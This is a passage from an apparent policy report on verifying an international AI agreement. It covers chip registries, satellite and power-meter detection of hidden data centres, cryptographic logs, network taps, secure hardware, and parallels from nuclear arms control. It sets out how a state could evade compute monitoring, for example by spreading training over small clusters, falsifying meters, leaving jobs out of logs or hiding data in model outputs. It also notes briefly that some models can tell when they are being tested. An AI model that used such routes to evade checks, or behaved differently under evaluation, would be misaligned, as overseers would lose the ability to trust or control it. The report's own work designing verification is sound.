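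Shavit expected older chips to matter less as newer and faster ones replaced them. Scher and colleagues object, in their draft agreement to prevent superintelligence, that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. The objection is sound, because 16,000 unmonitored H100s can train the same model regardless of how many new chips are in use elsewhere.

### Smuggled, Chinese-made and rented chips

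*Smuggled chips* appear in the maker's records under the wrong owner. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The middle estimate is almost nine times the number the updated example requires. Beijing could hardly list the smuggled chips without admitting that Chinese companies had evaded American export controls, which might lead to new penalties. Washington would probably have to promise not to use the declarations as evidence. Many in Congress would see this promise as an amnesty for smugglers, but without it the Chinese list would be false from the start.

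Chips made in China may never appear in a foreign company's records. The Chinese manufacturer SMIC can make Huawei's Ascend chips, and to count them, inspectors would have to monitor its plants. There they would also learn how many chips fail and how well American sanctions are working, and Beijing has strong reasons to hide both. Records outside China can also be misleading. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank, reported in 2025 that TSMC had made more than two million Ascend processors that reached Huawei through other companies. TSMC's records had the right number of chips but the wrong customer. Less efficient chips need more electricity for the same work, which makes a large site harder to hide from inspectors.

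Rented chips create the opposite problem, since the registry may show where they are and who owns them, but not who is using them. A Chinese company could split a training job among data centers in Malaysia, Japan and the Gulf, and each operator would see only its own part. The operators are still the best source of information about who is using the chips. Weijers, Veld and Baker examined 775 data center projects outside the United States and found that American companies ran 48% of them, weighted by investment. The US government could require those companies to report large customers, but it would depend on other governments or operators for information about the rest. The Chinese government has no comparable power over the companies that American developers rent from, so it would want the reports to go to both governments.

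### Searching from outside

States also look for secret sites with *national technical means*, their own ways of watching another country from outside, such as satellites and signals intelligence. These require no permission but work best on large targets.

Large data centers can be recognized by their cooling equipment. At about 10 megawatts, roughly the demand of 10,000 H100s, a building needs rows of cooling towers or large chillers, which are unusual for a building of only 2,000 square meters. At 1 megawatt, it can use the same chillers as a hospital or a supermarket, and a group of 100 H100s fits in a shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a program that recognizes data centers in satellite images. It found every site in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below. They caution that the 10-megawatt figure rests on that one analysis.

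Under the original assumptions, the 90-day run in the worked example would drop below the 10-megawatt limit after about 16 months of progress in training methods. With B200s, it would do so in about five months, and a cheater willing to spread the run over a year would already be below the limit.

The research group Epoch AI has done the closest thing to a public trial of satellite monitoring. Its *Methodology* describes finding sites through news, company announcements and social media, then estimating their power and computing capacity from satellite images, permits and disclosures. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* covered 13 American sites with about 15% of the AI compute delivered worldwide. Companies had announced many of these projects themselves, so finding them is little evidence of how well the method would find a hidden site.

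The method also works far better in the United States than in China. Only three of the 86 sites in Epoch's data are Chinese, although China has around 11% of the world's AI compute, measured by power, according to Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*. Globaia's *The Build-out* attributes the low count to the limits of open sources. Some large Chinese sites can still be studied, and Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page lists a November 2026 report on Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia. But an agreement that relied on public information would reveal much more about American companies than about Chinese ones.

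A determined government could put a site underground or inside a factory that already uses a lot of power. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. The seabed is a less likely hiding place. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) finds that power and cooling for 100,000 chips would be manageable there but repairs would not. Meta's training run for a Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s was interrupted about every three hours, and many faults in such clusters need a technician to fix them in person. Only about 60 ships in the world lay submarine cables, and they can be tracked.

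Inspectors could also trace large data centres through the makers of transformers, chillers and network switches, who know where they sent their equipment. Auditors can look for money that a company's accounts do not explain. Baker and colleagues class satellite images, financial audits and visits to suspect sites as supplements, since a capable state could defeat each of them. They put more weight on six other layers: security features in the chips, two kinds of monitoring device attached to the chips, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The layers reinforce one another, because a government that buries a data centre to hide it from satellites has to tell the builders, who could report it. But Biopreparat's huge staff kept the organisation's true scale secret for about fifteen years, so inspectors should not expect too much from insiders.

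### Power meters and random visits

Electricity records, if the inspector can trust them, can reveal much smaller sites. The power leaving a substation should equal the total on customers' meters plus small losses along the way. A larger gap means somebody is drawing unmetered power. The Canadian utility BC Hydro used this method in the 2010s against cannabis growers stealing power at up to 4,000 sites. Parshall estimates that each site drew 20 to 40 kilowatts, about as much as 16 H100s with their cooling, and reports that the utility cut the theft by more than 80%.

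A cheater could instead hide chips at the site of a large, legitimate electricity customer, behind the same meter. Parshall considers a run of 10²⁶ operations, completed within two years by groups of 16 chips that exchange results over the internet. The run would need about 131 sites, and about 235,000 American sites use enough electricity to hide a group. Inspectors choosing among those sites at random would need to make about 2,650 visits a year to have a 95% chance of finding at least one group within the two years.

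The number of visits needed depends on the punishment. If a government expected a punishment severe enough that a 67% chance of exposure would deter it, about 1,000 visits a year would be enough. Better training methods would raise the number. After two years of improvement, the run would need little more than 10²⁵ operations and about 15 sites, and inspectors would have to make over 20,000 visits a year. American workplace safety inspectors make about 30,000, so a national regulator could manage that many.

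Inspection would be much harder for a foreign inspector. Parshall's calculation assumes that the inspector can trust the meters, but a government hiding its own training run could falsify them. Koopmanschap and Barten do not examine how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement. No nuclear power has ever allowed a rival thousands of surprise visits a year. Daley (2026) recounts in *Proving the Negative* that in early 1963 Nikita Khrushchev offered the United States three inspections a year to check for secret underground nuclear tests, while Washington wanted seven. Both figures were political judgments about how much doubt a government could accept, and neither came from a scientist. The treaty the two countries signed that year did not cover underground tests.

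Daley fears a vicious circle. A government worried about spying restricts access, the restrictions leave doubt, opponents of the agreement use the doubt to demand more access, and the demand makes the government worry more about spying. Daley also warns that catching a banned training run after it has finished is too late, because copies of the model may already exist. This is a serious weakness of random visits, which may take two years to find anything under Parshall's scheme. Satellites are more likely to spot a large new site in time, since even the fastest builders need many months to finish one.

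### The INF Treaty

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to inspections that included permanent posts at each other's factories under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed on 8 December 1987. The treaty banned both countries' nuclear and conventional ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. By the deadline of 1 June 1991, the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 846 American and 1,846 Soviet.

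Each side first gave the other a list of its missiles, launchers and sites. Inspectors checked the lists in the summer of 1988, watched the missiles' destruction and confirmed that bases had closed. They could also visit declared sites at short notice, up to 20 times a year for the first three years, 15 for the next five and 10 for the last five. They gave at least 16 hours' notice but named the site only after landing, and their hosts then had nine hours to get them there. All inspections ended in 2001, although the ban had no end date.

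Each side permanently monitored one of the other's factories. Up to 30 American inspectors lived beside the gates of a Soviet missile plant at Votkinsk, and up to 30 Soviet inspectors lived beside those of a plant in Magna, Utah, that had made rocket motors for the American Pershing II. Votkinsk had assembled the SS-20, which the treaty banned, and still assembled the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed. The two missiles' first stages looked much alike. The Americans could measure any vehicle large enough to carry an SS-20, X-ray the missiles inside their canisters and open eight canisters a year. In March 1990 the Soviets shipped several missiles without a scan while the two sides argued over how the X-ray machine should work, but the monitoring continued.

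The treaty also barred each side from hiding its forces from the other's satellites. For the first three years, the Americans could ask the Soviets six times a year to open the roofs of the sheds at an SS-25 base and leave the missiles on display for 12 hours.

The treaty broke down over a missile built after the inspections had ended. In July 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which it later identified as the 9M729. According to American intelligence, the tests began in 2008. Russia first fired the missile more than 500 kilometers from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for weapons meant for ships or aircraft. It then fired it over shorter distances from a mobile launcher. The Americans argued that the tests together had produced a mobile missile with a banned range.

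Russia said that its 9M729 missile could fly no farther than 480 kilometers and displayed the missile's launcher and canister in January 2019. American officials stayed away because nobody can judge a missile's range by looking at its container. Russia in turn accused the United States of placing launchers in Romania that could fire banned cruise missiles. The United States left the INF Treaty on 2 August 2019. American officials also complained that China, which had never joined the treaty, had built many missiles of the banned types.

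### From missiles to chips

Scher and Thiergart propose something close to the INF sequence of a declaration, a first count, surprise visits and monitoring at the factory gates. Chips have an advantage here because each can carry a serial number that is hard to alter. Permanent monitoring would suit the few plants that make AI chips or join them to their memory. As an equivalent of the open roofs, each side could also ask the other a few times a year to uncover the cooling equipment at a large declared site while a satellite passes.

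But AI chips would be harder to track than missiles, because a box of them fits in a van, while a missile fills a railway car. A chip plant also makes far more processors than Votkinsk made missiles, so inspectors would need automatic counting and a way to tell AI chips from ordinary ones. Most of the relevant factories are in Taiwan and South Korea, so a treaty between Washington and Beijing could not open them to inspectors. Chinese inspectors at TSMC's gates would be especially contentious because Beijing claims Taiwan.

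Compliance with the INF Treaty was easier to check because the treaty completely banned the missiles it covered. After the deadline for eliminating them, a single SS-20 anywhere would have proved a violation. AI chips would remain legal, so finding 20,000 of them would prove nothing until inspectors had compared them with the registry and learned what the chips were being used for.

The 9M729 dispute suggests that inspections should last as long as the rule they support. It also shows how slowly governments can act on what they know. Six years passed between the first tests and the public accusation, and another five before the treaty ended. A 90-day training run requires a much faster procedure. If American satellites spotted an unlisted site, for instance, Beijing might have ten days to explain it and ten more to admit inspectors.

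### The MIRI draft agreement

The most demanding design comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the American nonprofit where Scher and colleagues work. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, a quantity that cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep their chips in a monitored facility. Intelligence and law enforcement agencies would search for existing chips, and inspectors would at first have constant physical access to them. The United States and China would lead an executive council, and members could respond to violations with anything from sanctions to direct disruption of a project.

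The 16-chip limit would become less effective as training methods improved. At the 8-bit rate, 16 H100s would need about two and a half years to complete 10²⁴ operations. But if training methods kept improving threefold a year, then after two years the same chips could match the result in about three months. The draft therefore also bans research that would make general AI models more capable or undermine the monitoring. It estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such work, few enough to check on through interviews and whistleblowers.

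Scher and colleagues concede that the plan would give up useful AI, end the American lead, hurt industry and financial markets, and risk leaking secrets. By their figures, DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴. The plan would therefore forbid companies to train models with as much compute as these two, which anyone can already download. They reply that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify these drawbacks. That argument depends on accepting the estimate, and Trump has called fears of this kind a conspiracy.

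Critics also fear that governments would abuse the power to track chips and question researchers. Scher and colleagues answer that a race could leave superintelligence in the hands of one to ten people, which would be worse. This argument will not persuade anyone who doubts that superintelligence is near, since the surveillance would begin immediately.

Another objection is that the chips would still exist, so a country could expel the inspectors and start training, perhaps before others could react. The draft accepts this risk to keep today's AI services running.

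The most practical objection is that inspectors might not find violations. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* argues that a secret network would need technicians to visit tens of thousands of sites, so someone would reveal it. Parshall's figures support this for a run of 10²⁷ operations, which would take about 34,000 groups of 16 chips if each group stayed within the draft's memory limit. But a run of 10²⁶ operations would take only about 300 groups, and one of 10²⁵ about 15. Even the 10²⁵ run would be ten times the draft's limit, and a government could easily find enough loyal technicians for 15 sites. The draft therefore depends heavily on finding nearly all existing chips at the start and on stopping the research that makes small clusters more useful.

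Scher and colleagues acknowledge that no government is ready for such an agreement and suggest building toward it in stages, starting with transparency. This first stage could be useful even to governments that reject the later ones. If Washington and Beijing each declared every AI data center above 10 megawatts, each could check much of the other's list by satellite, without sending inspectors. Each government would then need to explain any large site missing from its list.

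## Checking what a model or data centre does without exposing secrets

If both governments listed their large data centers and counted the chips inside, each would know how much computing the other could do, but not what the chips were being used for. The same 32,000 chips can be used to answer customers' questions or to train a model that would fail the test for biological weapons. To enforce the model clause on biological weapons, an inspector would need to know whether the model now in use is the one that passed the test, and whether the data center has trained any undeclared models.

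An inspector who could copy everything would soon find out what a model or data centre does, but no government would allow it. A frontier model's parameters fit on a few disks, and anyone who copied them would have the model.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) examines how a country could prove what its data centres do without exposing its models, code or military work. It concludes that nobody can yet verify compliance with rules on data-centre computing, but that five years of serious effort should make it possible. Its assumptions are deliberately pessimistic, for example that developers could spread training across many small sites and that armed forces would use AI for secret work. Most of the tools it discusses exist in some form, but they are hard to trust when the inspected country, the *host*, owns the building and the *inspector*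 works for its rival.

### Fingerprints and signed logs

A *hash function* turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, called a hash. The smallest change to the file produces a different hash, and nobody can work back from the hash to the file. A developer can therefore give an inspector a model's hash, the "digital fingerprint" in the model clause, without giving away the model. Hashing takes little computing power, and programmers use it every day. For an open-weight model, anyone can hash the published file and compare the result with the hash on the test certificate. But even light retraining changes the hash, so the rule would have to define which changes require a new test.

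Hashes can also protect a log of everything a data center does:

1. For each job, the equipment records the code, the data, the result and the chips involved.
2. It hashes the record and signs the hash with a secret key that belongs to that machine.
3. The host sends the signed hashes to the inspector and keeps the records.
4. Later, the inspector picks some hashes at random. The host must produce the matching records at a secure site, where approved software checks them and shows the inspector only the verdict.

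The log proves that the host has not changed a record since sending its hash, but not that the record was true or that the host logged every job.

### How many jobs to check

Suppose that 1% of the jobs in a log break the rule. By the formula for spot checks on chips, *n* random checks miss every violation with probability 0.99ⁿ. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, this must be no more than 0.05, and so

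**n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1**

The inspector therefore needs 299 checks, whether the log lists 100,000 jobs or 100 million. Deterrence may require far fewer. In the earlier example, a cheater gained 10 if undetected and lost 30 if exposed, so a chance of exposure above 25% was enough to deter cheating, and 29 checks would provide that.

Rare violations are harder to find. A secret training run could be one job among a million, and 299 random checks would have a 0.03% chance of finding it. Inspectors could avoid this problem by sampling random hours of chip time instead of random jobs. If the run used 32,000 of a site's 100,000 chips for 90 days, it would take up almost a third of the site's chip time in that period, and eight samples would have a 95% chance of hitting it.

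The calculation assumes a fair draw, correct checks and a complete log. A fair draw is easy to arrange. Each side picks a secret number and sends the other a hash of it, then both reveal their numbers and combine them to select the jobs, so neither side can control which jobs are chosen.

Making checks accurate is harder, but inspectors can partly make up for inaccurate checks by running more of them. If each check detects only half of violations, they need 598 checks instead of 299. False alarms are also a problem. If 1% of honest jobs look suspicious, 299 checks will produce about three accusations against a country that has done nothing wrong.

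The weakest assumption between rivals is that the log is complete. No number of checks can find a job that the host never logged, and a host that wants to cheat has a strong reason to leave it out. A domestic regulator that suspected a gap could seize the machines and question the staff, but a foreign inspector could do neither, so the host would have to prove that nothing was missing.

### Recording what enters and leaves

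One way to test whether a log is complete is to watch the cables. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, designed a device that would sit where a data center's network meets the outside world. It would work as follows:

1. Inspectors confirm that every cable out of the building runs through the device, and both sides keep the building under watch.
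2. The device overwrites the parts of each data packet that could hide a message, using random numbers that both sides helped to generate. It then releases the packets on a fixed schedule.
3. It hashes the contents and sends only the hashes to the inspector. Optical splitters, which contain no electronics, let each side check the other's equipment by copying the light in the cables.
4. The inspector later picks hashes at random, and the host must show which declared jobs produced that traffic.

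A host could still train a secret model inside the building, but it would struggle to send the finished model out through the cables without leaving a record. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of exposing a host that misreported 0.1% of its records.

A demonstration device is expected to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, and storing the traffic should add a negligible amount to a data centre's costs. Nobody has yet tested the whole design in hardware. A software simulation handled 39 megabits a second, while a typical cable at the edge of a data centre carries about 2,500 times as much. Faster equipment already exists for each part of the design, and some of it is used in financial markets. The largest known weakness is that a model's answers are not perfectly predictable, which leaves some room to hide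 information in them.

A network device could also limit traffic instead of recording it. Chips that train a large model together exchange enormous amounts of data, while a group of chips answering users' questions sends very little outside the group. Scher and Thiergart considered capping the traffic between groups of chips at a level that would allow them to serve users but not to train a large model together. A cap reveals almost nothing about the host's work. But researchers are learning to train models with less communication, so the cap would have to be tightened over time.

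Measuring electricity use is a separate way to check what chips are doing. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) measures the current drawn by an Nvidia H200, including when training was hidden inside a job declared as serving users. A working inspection system would require much more than measurements on a laboratory chip. Harack and colleagues also warn that very detailed power readings can expose the secrets that inspections are supposed to protect. Totals for a whole site are safer but reveal less about the work being done.

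### Repeating part of the work

A complete log can still contain false entries. Shavit's scheme would catch these by repeating part of the training. The chips would save copies of the model at intervals, and the developer would hash them and keep a record of the data and settings used in between. An inspector would choose two copies, and a trusted machine would start from the earlier one, repeat the recorded steps and check whether the result matched the later one. If a developer had declared harmless data but trained on pathogen research, the results would not match.

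Repeating 1% of a run of 10²⁶ operations would occupy about 950 H100s for a month. That is a practical number compared with the 32,000 chips that did the original work, but the scheme isn't ready. It needs chips that can save trustworthy copies of a model, and that feature did not exist when Harack and colleagues reviewed the scheme. Chips also round numbers slightly differently depending on how they divide up the work, so even an honest repeat may not match the original exactly.

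Engineers have made more progress on reproducing a model's answers than on reproducing its training. Cankaya and colleagues report that the same hardware and software can already reproduce an answer bit for bit if the settings stay fixed. In April 2026 the Chinese developer DeepSeek published software that does this for its V4 model, reportedly with little loss of speed. American inspectors can study that software themselves.

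### Secure hardware

Some AI chips can produce evidence of which software they have loaded. Nvidia's chips since the H100 offer *confidential computing*, which hides a job's code and data from everyone else, including the owner of the machine. The manufacturer puts a secret key in each chip. When a job starts, the chip hashes the software it has loaded and signs the hash with this key. The inspector checks that the signature is valid and that the hash matches that of the approved software. If so, the approved software ran on a genuine chip. The two countries could use this to test a closed model. The host would load the model, the inspector would load secret test questions, and only the score would come out.

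The feature adds little overhead on chips that already have it, and Nvidia advertises that its Blackwell chips run protected jobs across large clusters at close to normal speed. Companies already sell services based on the same idea. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) cites Microsoft's service for running language models in protected machines and a technical approach published by Anthropic as signs that the method is becoming practical.

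However, those services protect customers from a cloud company, not from a government that has the chips in its own laboratories. Nvidia does not claim that the H100's protection can withstand sophisticated physical attacks. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that the technology still needs research before regulators or treaty inspectors can rely on it. The signature is also only as trustworthy as the manufacturer, so Beijing would have to trust Nvidia's keys and Washington Huawei's.

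### Cryptographic proofs

A *zero-knowledge proof* could remove the need to trust a chip by showing mathematically that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The developer gives the inspector the model's hash, then runs the model and produces both an answer and a proof that a model with that hash gave that answer to that question. The inspector can check the proof on an ordinary computer, and forging one is practically impossible.

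However, producing a proof takes a lot of computing. In 2024, a University of Waterloo system called zkLLM took up to 15 minutes to prove that a model with 13 billion parameters had processed one text correctly. Later systems are probably faster, but training a frontier model involves billions of such texts. A proof also doesn't cover the host's other calculations, so it cannot rule out a secret training run.

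| Tool | What it can show | What it cannot show | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed log | The host did not change a record later | That the log is complete and true | The cryptography is in everyday use |
| Network tap | What entered and left by cable | What happened inside | Designed and partly simulated |
| Partial re-run | A stretch of work happened as declared | That nothing else happened | Nearly practical for answers, not for training |
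| Secure hardware | Approved software ran on a genuine chip | What other chips did | On sale, but not proven against a hostile state |
| Zero-knowledge proof | One calculation was correct | That there were no others | Too slow for frontier training |

### A neutral data center

No tool in the table is enough on its own, so Harack and colleagues combine several. The host's data center would hash its work using secure hardware, network taps or both. The host would then send encrypted records to a second data center, on neutral territory, that both countries had inspected and continued to monitor. Software there would confirm that the records matched the earlier hashes and check whether they complied with the rule. Both governments would see the result, and the neutral center would delete the data.

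This arrangement could also stop a developer from using a model before it passed the test. The host's equipment would encrypt the finished model with two keys, one from each country, so that neither country could open it alone. The inspector would release its key once the model passed. This would be especially valuable for open-weight models. But either government could withhold its key to delay a commercial rival, so the agreement would need a strict deadline for releasing keys.

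The center could only apply rules that software can check. It could run the public screening test in the model clause, but not the trial in which 200 people plan laboratory work. It also could not fully check a model that uses the internet as it works, because data would flow through services that nobody is monitoring. This is a serious gap now that leading models routinely work as agents.

Military data centres are even harder to check because their location may be secret. Harack and colleagues suggest putting the chips in shipping containers, an idea they call highly speculative. Both sides would inspect a container before the host moved it to an undisclosed place, and sensors inside would then report any tampering over the host's network. The arrangement might be more acceptable if armed forces trained their models at known sites and used the containers only to run them.

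Even perfect evidence from declared sites would not reveal an undeclared one. Baker and colleagues stress that a verification system is only as strong as its weakest part, so these tools cannot replace the search for hidden chips.

### The Trilateral Initiative

The United States and Russia had a similar problem with plutonium in the 1990s. Both had large amounts left over from weapons and wanted to show that it would not be used in weapons again. But the shape and exact composition of the pieces were secret, and revealing them to international inspectors could have helped other countries build a bomb. In 1996 the two governments and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities worldwide, began the Trilateral Initiative to find a solution.

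The participants first looked for an instrument that could not detect anything secret but found none, according to *The Trilateral Initiative* by Thomas Shea, who ran the IAEA's office for the project. They decided instead to take full measurements and put them behind an *information barrier*, equipment that shows the inspector only the agreed answer.

*Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium* (Langner, Hsue and colleagues, 2001) describes a way to check classified plutonium without revealing the secret measurements. Detectors would measure the radiation from a closed container. Computers in a shielded cabinet would then check whether the container held plutonium, whether the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 was below 0.1, as it is in weapons, and whether the mass was above an agreed minimum. The inspector would see only a yes or a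 no. The computers had no hard drives, and if anyone opened the cabinet during a secret measurement, a separate circuit would cut the power and erase the data.

The machine also had an open mode, in which inspectors could see every reading from unclassified test samples, to show them that its answers were genuine. The measuring equipment received no signal about which mode was on, so it should have worked the same way in both. Testers of AI models would like the same assurance, since some models can tell when they are being tested. But secrecy made the machine hard to repair. Two American prototypes developed faults that appeared only in secure mode, when engineers could not see what was wrong.

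The participants did not try to prove that the plutonium came from real warheads. They judged that cheating could matter strategically if about 1% of the monitored stock was diverted, and used that figure to calculate how many items to sample. The 299-check example is based on the same share.

By November 2001 the United States and Russia were close to a model agreement, but the new Bush and Putin administrations were less interested. In September 2002 the parties declared the project a success and closed it. The two countries were then supposed to negotiate agreements with the IAEA to use the system, but they never did.

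The project's final report said that no technical problem stood in the way. VCDNP's *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative* (2014), an account of a seminar in Vienna, records Shea's later view that one problem remained unsolved: how one party could check the equipment without making the others trust it less. The host has to be certain that the device leaks nothing, and the inspector has to be certain that it contains no hidden switch. If the inspector takes it away for examination, the host may fear that it still holds secret data or will come back altered, but if the host keeps it, the inspector may fear that the host will tamper with it.

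Kütt and Glaser (2019) reported in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* that after almost thirty years of research, no device for inspecting warheads had satisfied both sides. They built a prototype around an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s whose processor has only about 4,200 transistors. Engineers can examine every transistor, and its designers in the 1970s could hardly have planned to cheat in a warhead inspection decades later. The prototype could detect subtle differences in radiation within two to three minutes.

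### Checking without measuring the secret

Another way to protect a secret is never to record it. Glaser, Barak and Goldston explain the idea with marbles in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*. Alice has two bags with the same number of marbles and wants to prove this to Bob without revealing the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets, putting the same large, random number of marbles in both buckets of each pair. Bob chooses nine pairs and counts them. Alice then empties one bag into each bucket of the last pair, and Bob counts those too. If the totals match, the bags almost certainly did too, because if Alice had rigged one pair, there was only a one in ten chance that Bob would leave it until last. But Bob doesn't know how many marbles were in those last buckets to begin with, so he can't work out how many came from the bags.

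The three scientists developed the method further in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014). An inspector would send neutrons through a warhead already known to be genuine and through the one under test. Before the measurement, the host would secretly load the detectors with the negative of the image a genuine warhead should produce. A genuine warhead's image and the negative would add up to a blank, but a pattern would appear if someone had removed plutonium. The inspector would choose at random which set of detectors to use on which warhead. Glaser (2015) puts the inspector's confidence at 50% after one round and 95% after five.

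*A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (Philippe, Goldston and colleagues, 2016) then showed that the method worked on physical test objects. The detectors had no electronics, so neither side had to trust a chip.

The method needs a genuine item for comparison, so its use to AI inspectors is limited. They could use it to check whether a server still runs the model that passed its test, but hashes already do that well. No genuine item can show whether a new model is dangerous, so someone has to run the model and see what it can do, which requires equipment that both sides trust.

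### Who could build the equipment

An Apple IIe would be far too slow to inspect a data center, where a network tap must handle millions of packets a second. Using modern chips would bring back the suspicion of hidden functions that old chips were meant to avoid. China has questioned Nvidia about hidden functions in its H20 chip, and the United States has kept Huawei's equipment out of American telephone networks.

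Neither government could settle its doubts by examining the chips. An advanced chip has tens of billions of transistors in dozens of layers, and Harack and colleagues know of no way to map them without destroying the chip. Mapping one chip also wouldn't show that the next is the same. Making advanced chips together would expose the trade secrets of companies such as TSMC and Nvidia. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers et al., 2026) finds that no single technique secures chip production well enough. It recommends several layers of protection, with the strictest for the most critical chips, and checks by neutral bodies.

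A neutral country could make the devices. Singapore, for example, has hosted the scientific meetings on AI safety and has factories that make older, simpler chips. But American and Taiwanese companies run some of the largest factories there, which Beijing might not accept, and US and Chinese intelligence services would have a strong reason to infiltrate any supplier. Alternatively, the two governments could produce a batch together and let each side take apart a random sample. That would probably expose a plot that required rigging many devices, but not one that required rigging only one.

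A better approach may be for each side to bring its own equipment. The network tap designed by Cankaya and colleagues needs no processor that both countries trust. Harack and colleagues suggest that two or three independently built devices could hash the same traffic and raise an alarm if the results differed. If a Chinese device in a Chinese data center falsified a hash, the result would not match the one from the American device beside it. The American device could send out secrets only through a cable that Chinese engineers were watching.

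Harack and colleagues think engineers could build and install this kind of equipment outside the chips after perhaps several months of focused work, whereas new security features inside AI chips would take years to reach enough machines. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Hardware AI Governance Lab* expected to release its first design specification for such equipment in late 2026. Work on the equipment that verified the INF Treaty began years before the signing. American and Chinese engineers could likewise start testing a network tap before their governments agree on any rule to check with it.

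## Running joint laboratory work and joint tests

American and Chinese engineers could also practice testing models together before their governments agree on a rule. The model clause on biological weapons would require each government to accept test certificates from the other's testing body. Neither government has much reason to do so until the two bodies have tested the same model and got roughly the same result.

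Some kinds of joint work reveal more than others. In *parallel tests*, each team tests the same model separately with its own methods, then they compare results. Each learns the other's scores and perhaps a little about its methods. In a *shared test*, both teams run the same tasks under the same rules, so each sees how the other writes tasks, sets up a model and grades its work. In a *joint laboratory*, the teams work side by side for months or years. This is the best way to develop inspection equipment that both sides trust, but people who work together every day find it hard to keep to an agreed list of subjects.

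In nuclear weapons work, the United States tried joint tests with the Soviet Union in the 1980s and something close to a joint laboratory with China in the 1990s.

### Seismometers beside the test sites

In July 1974, Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Both governments said they were observing it, but the US Senate did not consent to it for sixteen years. The main stated obstacle was the difficulty of measuring the explosions. Seismologists can estimate the size of a distant explosion from how much the ground shakes, but only if they know how well the rock around the test site carries seismic waves.

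*The Politics of Verification* (Van der Vink and Paine, 1993) describes how the United States overestimated the size of Soviet nuclear tests. In 1965 the United States set off an 80-kiloton explosion in Alaska, and a formula based on tests in Nevada put it at 300 kilotons. Hot rock deep under Nevada absorbs much of the signal, while the rock under Alaska and the Soviet test sites does not, so the formula gave estimates that were too high for those places. In 1977 the US Air Force's scientific reviewers accepted that estimates of Soviet tests needed a correction, but as a precaution they applied only about half the correction the data suggested. Largely because of this choice, American officials accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations throughout the 1980s.

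Christopher Paine, one of the two authors, worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), a private American environmental group that wanted a complete nuclear test ban. On 28 May 1986 the NRDC agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to put three seismic stations around the main nuclear test site in each country. American university researchers set up the first one in Kazakhstan six weeks later, on 9 July, according to *A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program*. The same day, the Soviet leadership formally backed the scientists' agreement in a decision titled *On building seismic stations* (1986).

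The American half of the project went less smoothly. The Natural Resources Defense Council's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) put the first year's cost at $2.4 million and reported problems with visas. The Reagan administration would let Soviet seismologists visit the proposed sites near the Nevada test range only if they also watched a nuclear test and a demonstration of CORRTEX, Washington's preferred measuring method. The Soviet side replied that the seismologists were the wrong delegation for that, and the NRDC kept choosing sites without them.

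The stations showed that Moscow would accept American instruments on its territory, though they did not verify the treaty. In April 1988 a consortium of American universities and the US Geological Survey began a larger program with the Soviet Academy, with about 20 planned stations.

### The Joint Verification Experiment

CORRTEX measures the size of an explosion from close by. Workers drill a second hole about ten meters from the bomb and lower a cable into it. The shock wave crushes the cable, and the speed at which the cable shortens indicates the size of the explosion. The method requires the rival's technicians to be at the test site beforehand, so it can't detect a secret test. It also requires an accurate measurement of the distance to the bomb, because an error of one meter changes the estimate by about 50 kilotons for a test near the limit.

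To settle the dispute over measurement, the two governments agreed that each would measure one of the other's explosions. Specialists from both countries' weapons laboratories worked out the procedure with diplomats in Geneva, and the foreign ministers signed the agreement in Moscow in May 1988, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*. Technicians from both countries had been working together in Nevada since April, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat*, and each side was to share its data from both CORRTEX and distant seismic stations. The Nevada explosion took place on 17 August and the Soviet one, at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, on 14 September.

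In Nevada, CORRTEX gave readings of about 155 to 163 kilotons, above the treaty limit, while the Soviet seismic estimate was 140 kilotons. The State Department declared that the test had complied, but the Soviet news agency TASS reported that an American device had shown the United States violating the treaty. The CORRTEX readings were compatible with the Soviet estimate. The US government claimed an accuracy of about 30% for CORRTEX, so an explosion of 140 kilotons could have produced any reading from about 108 to 182. If American officials had got the same readings from a Soviet test a few years earlier, they might well have accused the Soviet Union of cheating.

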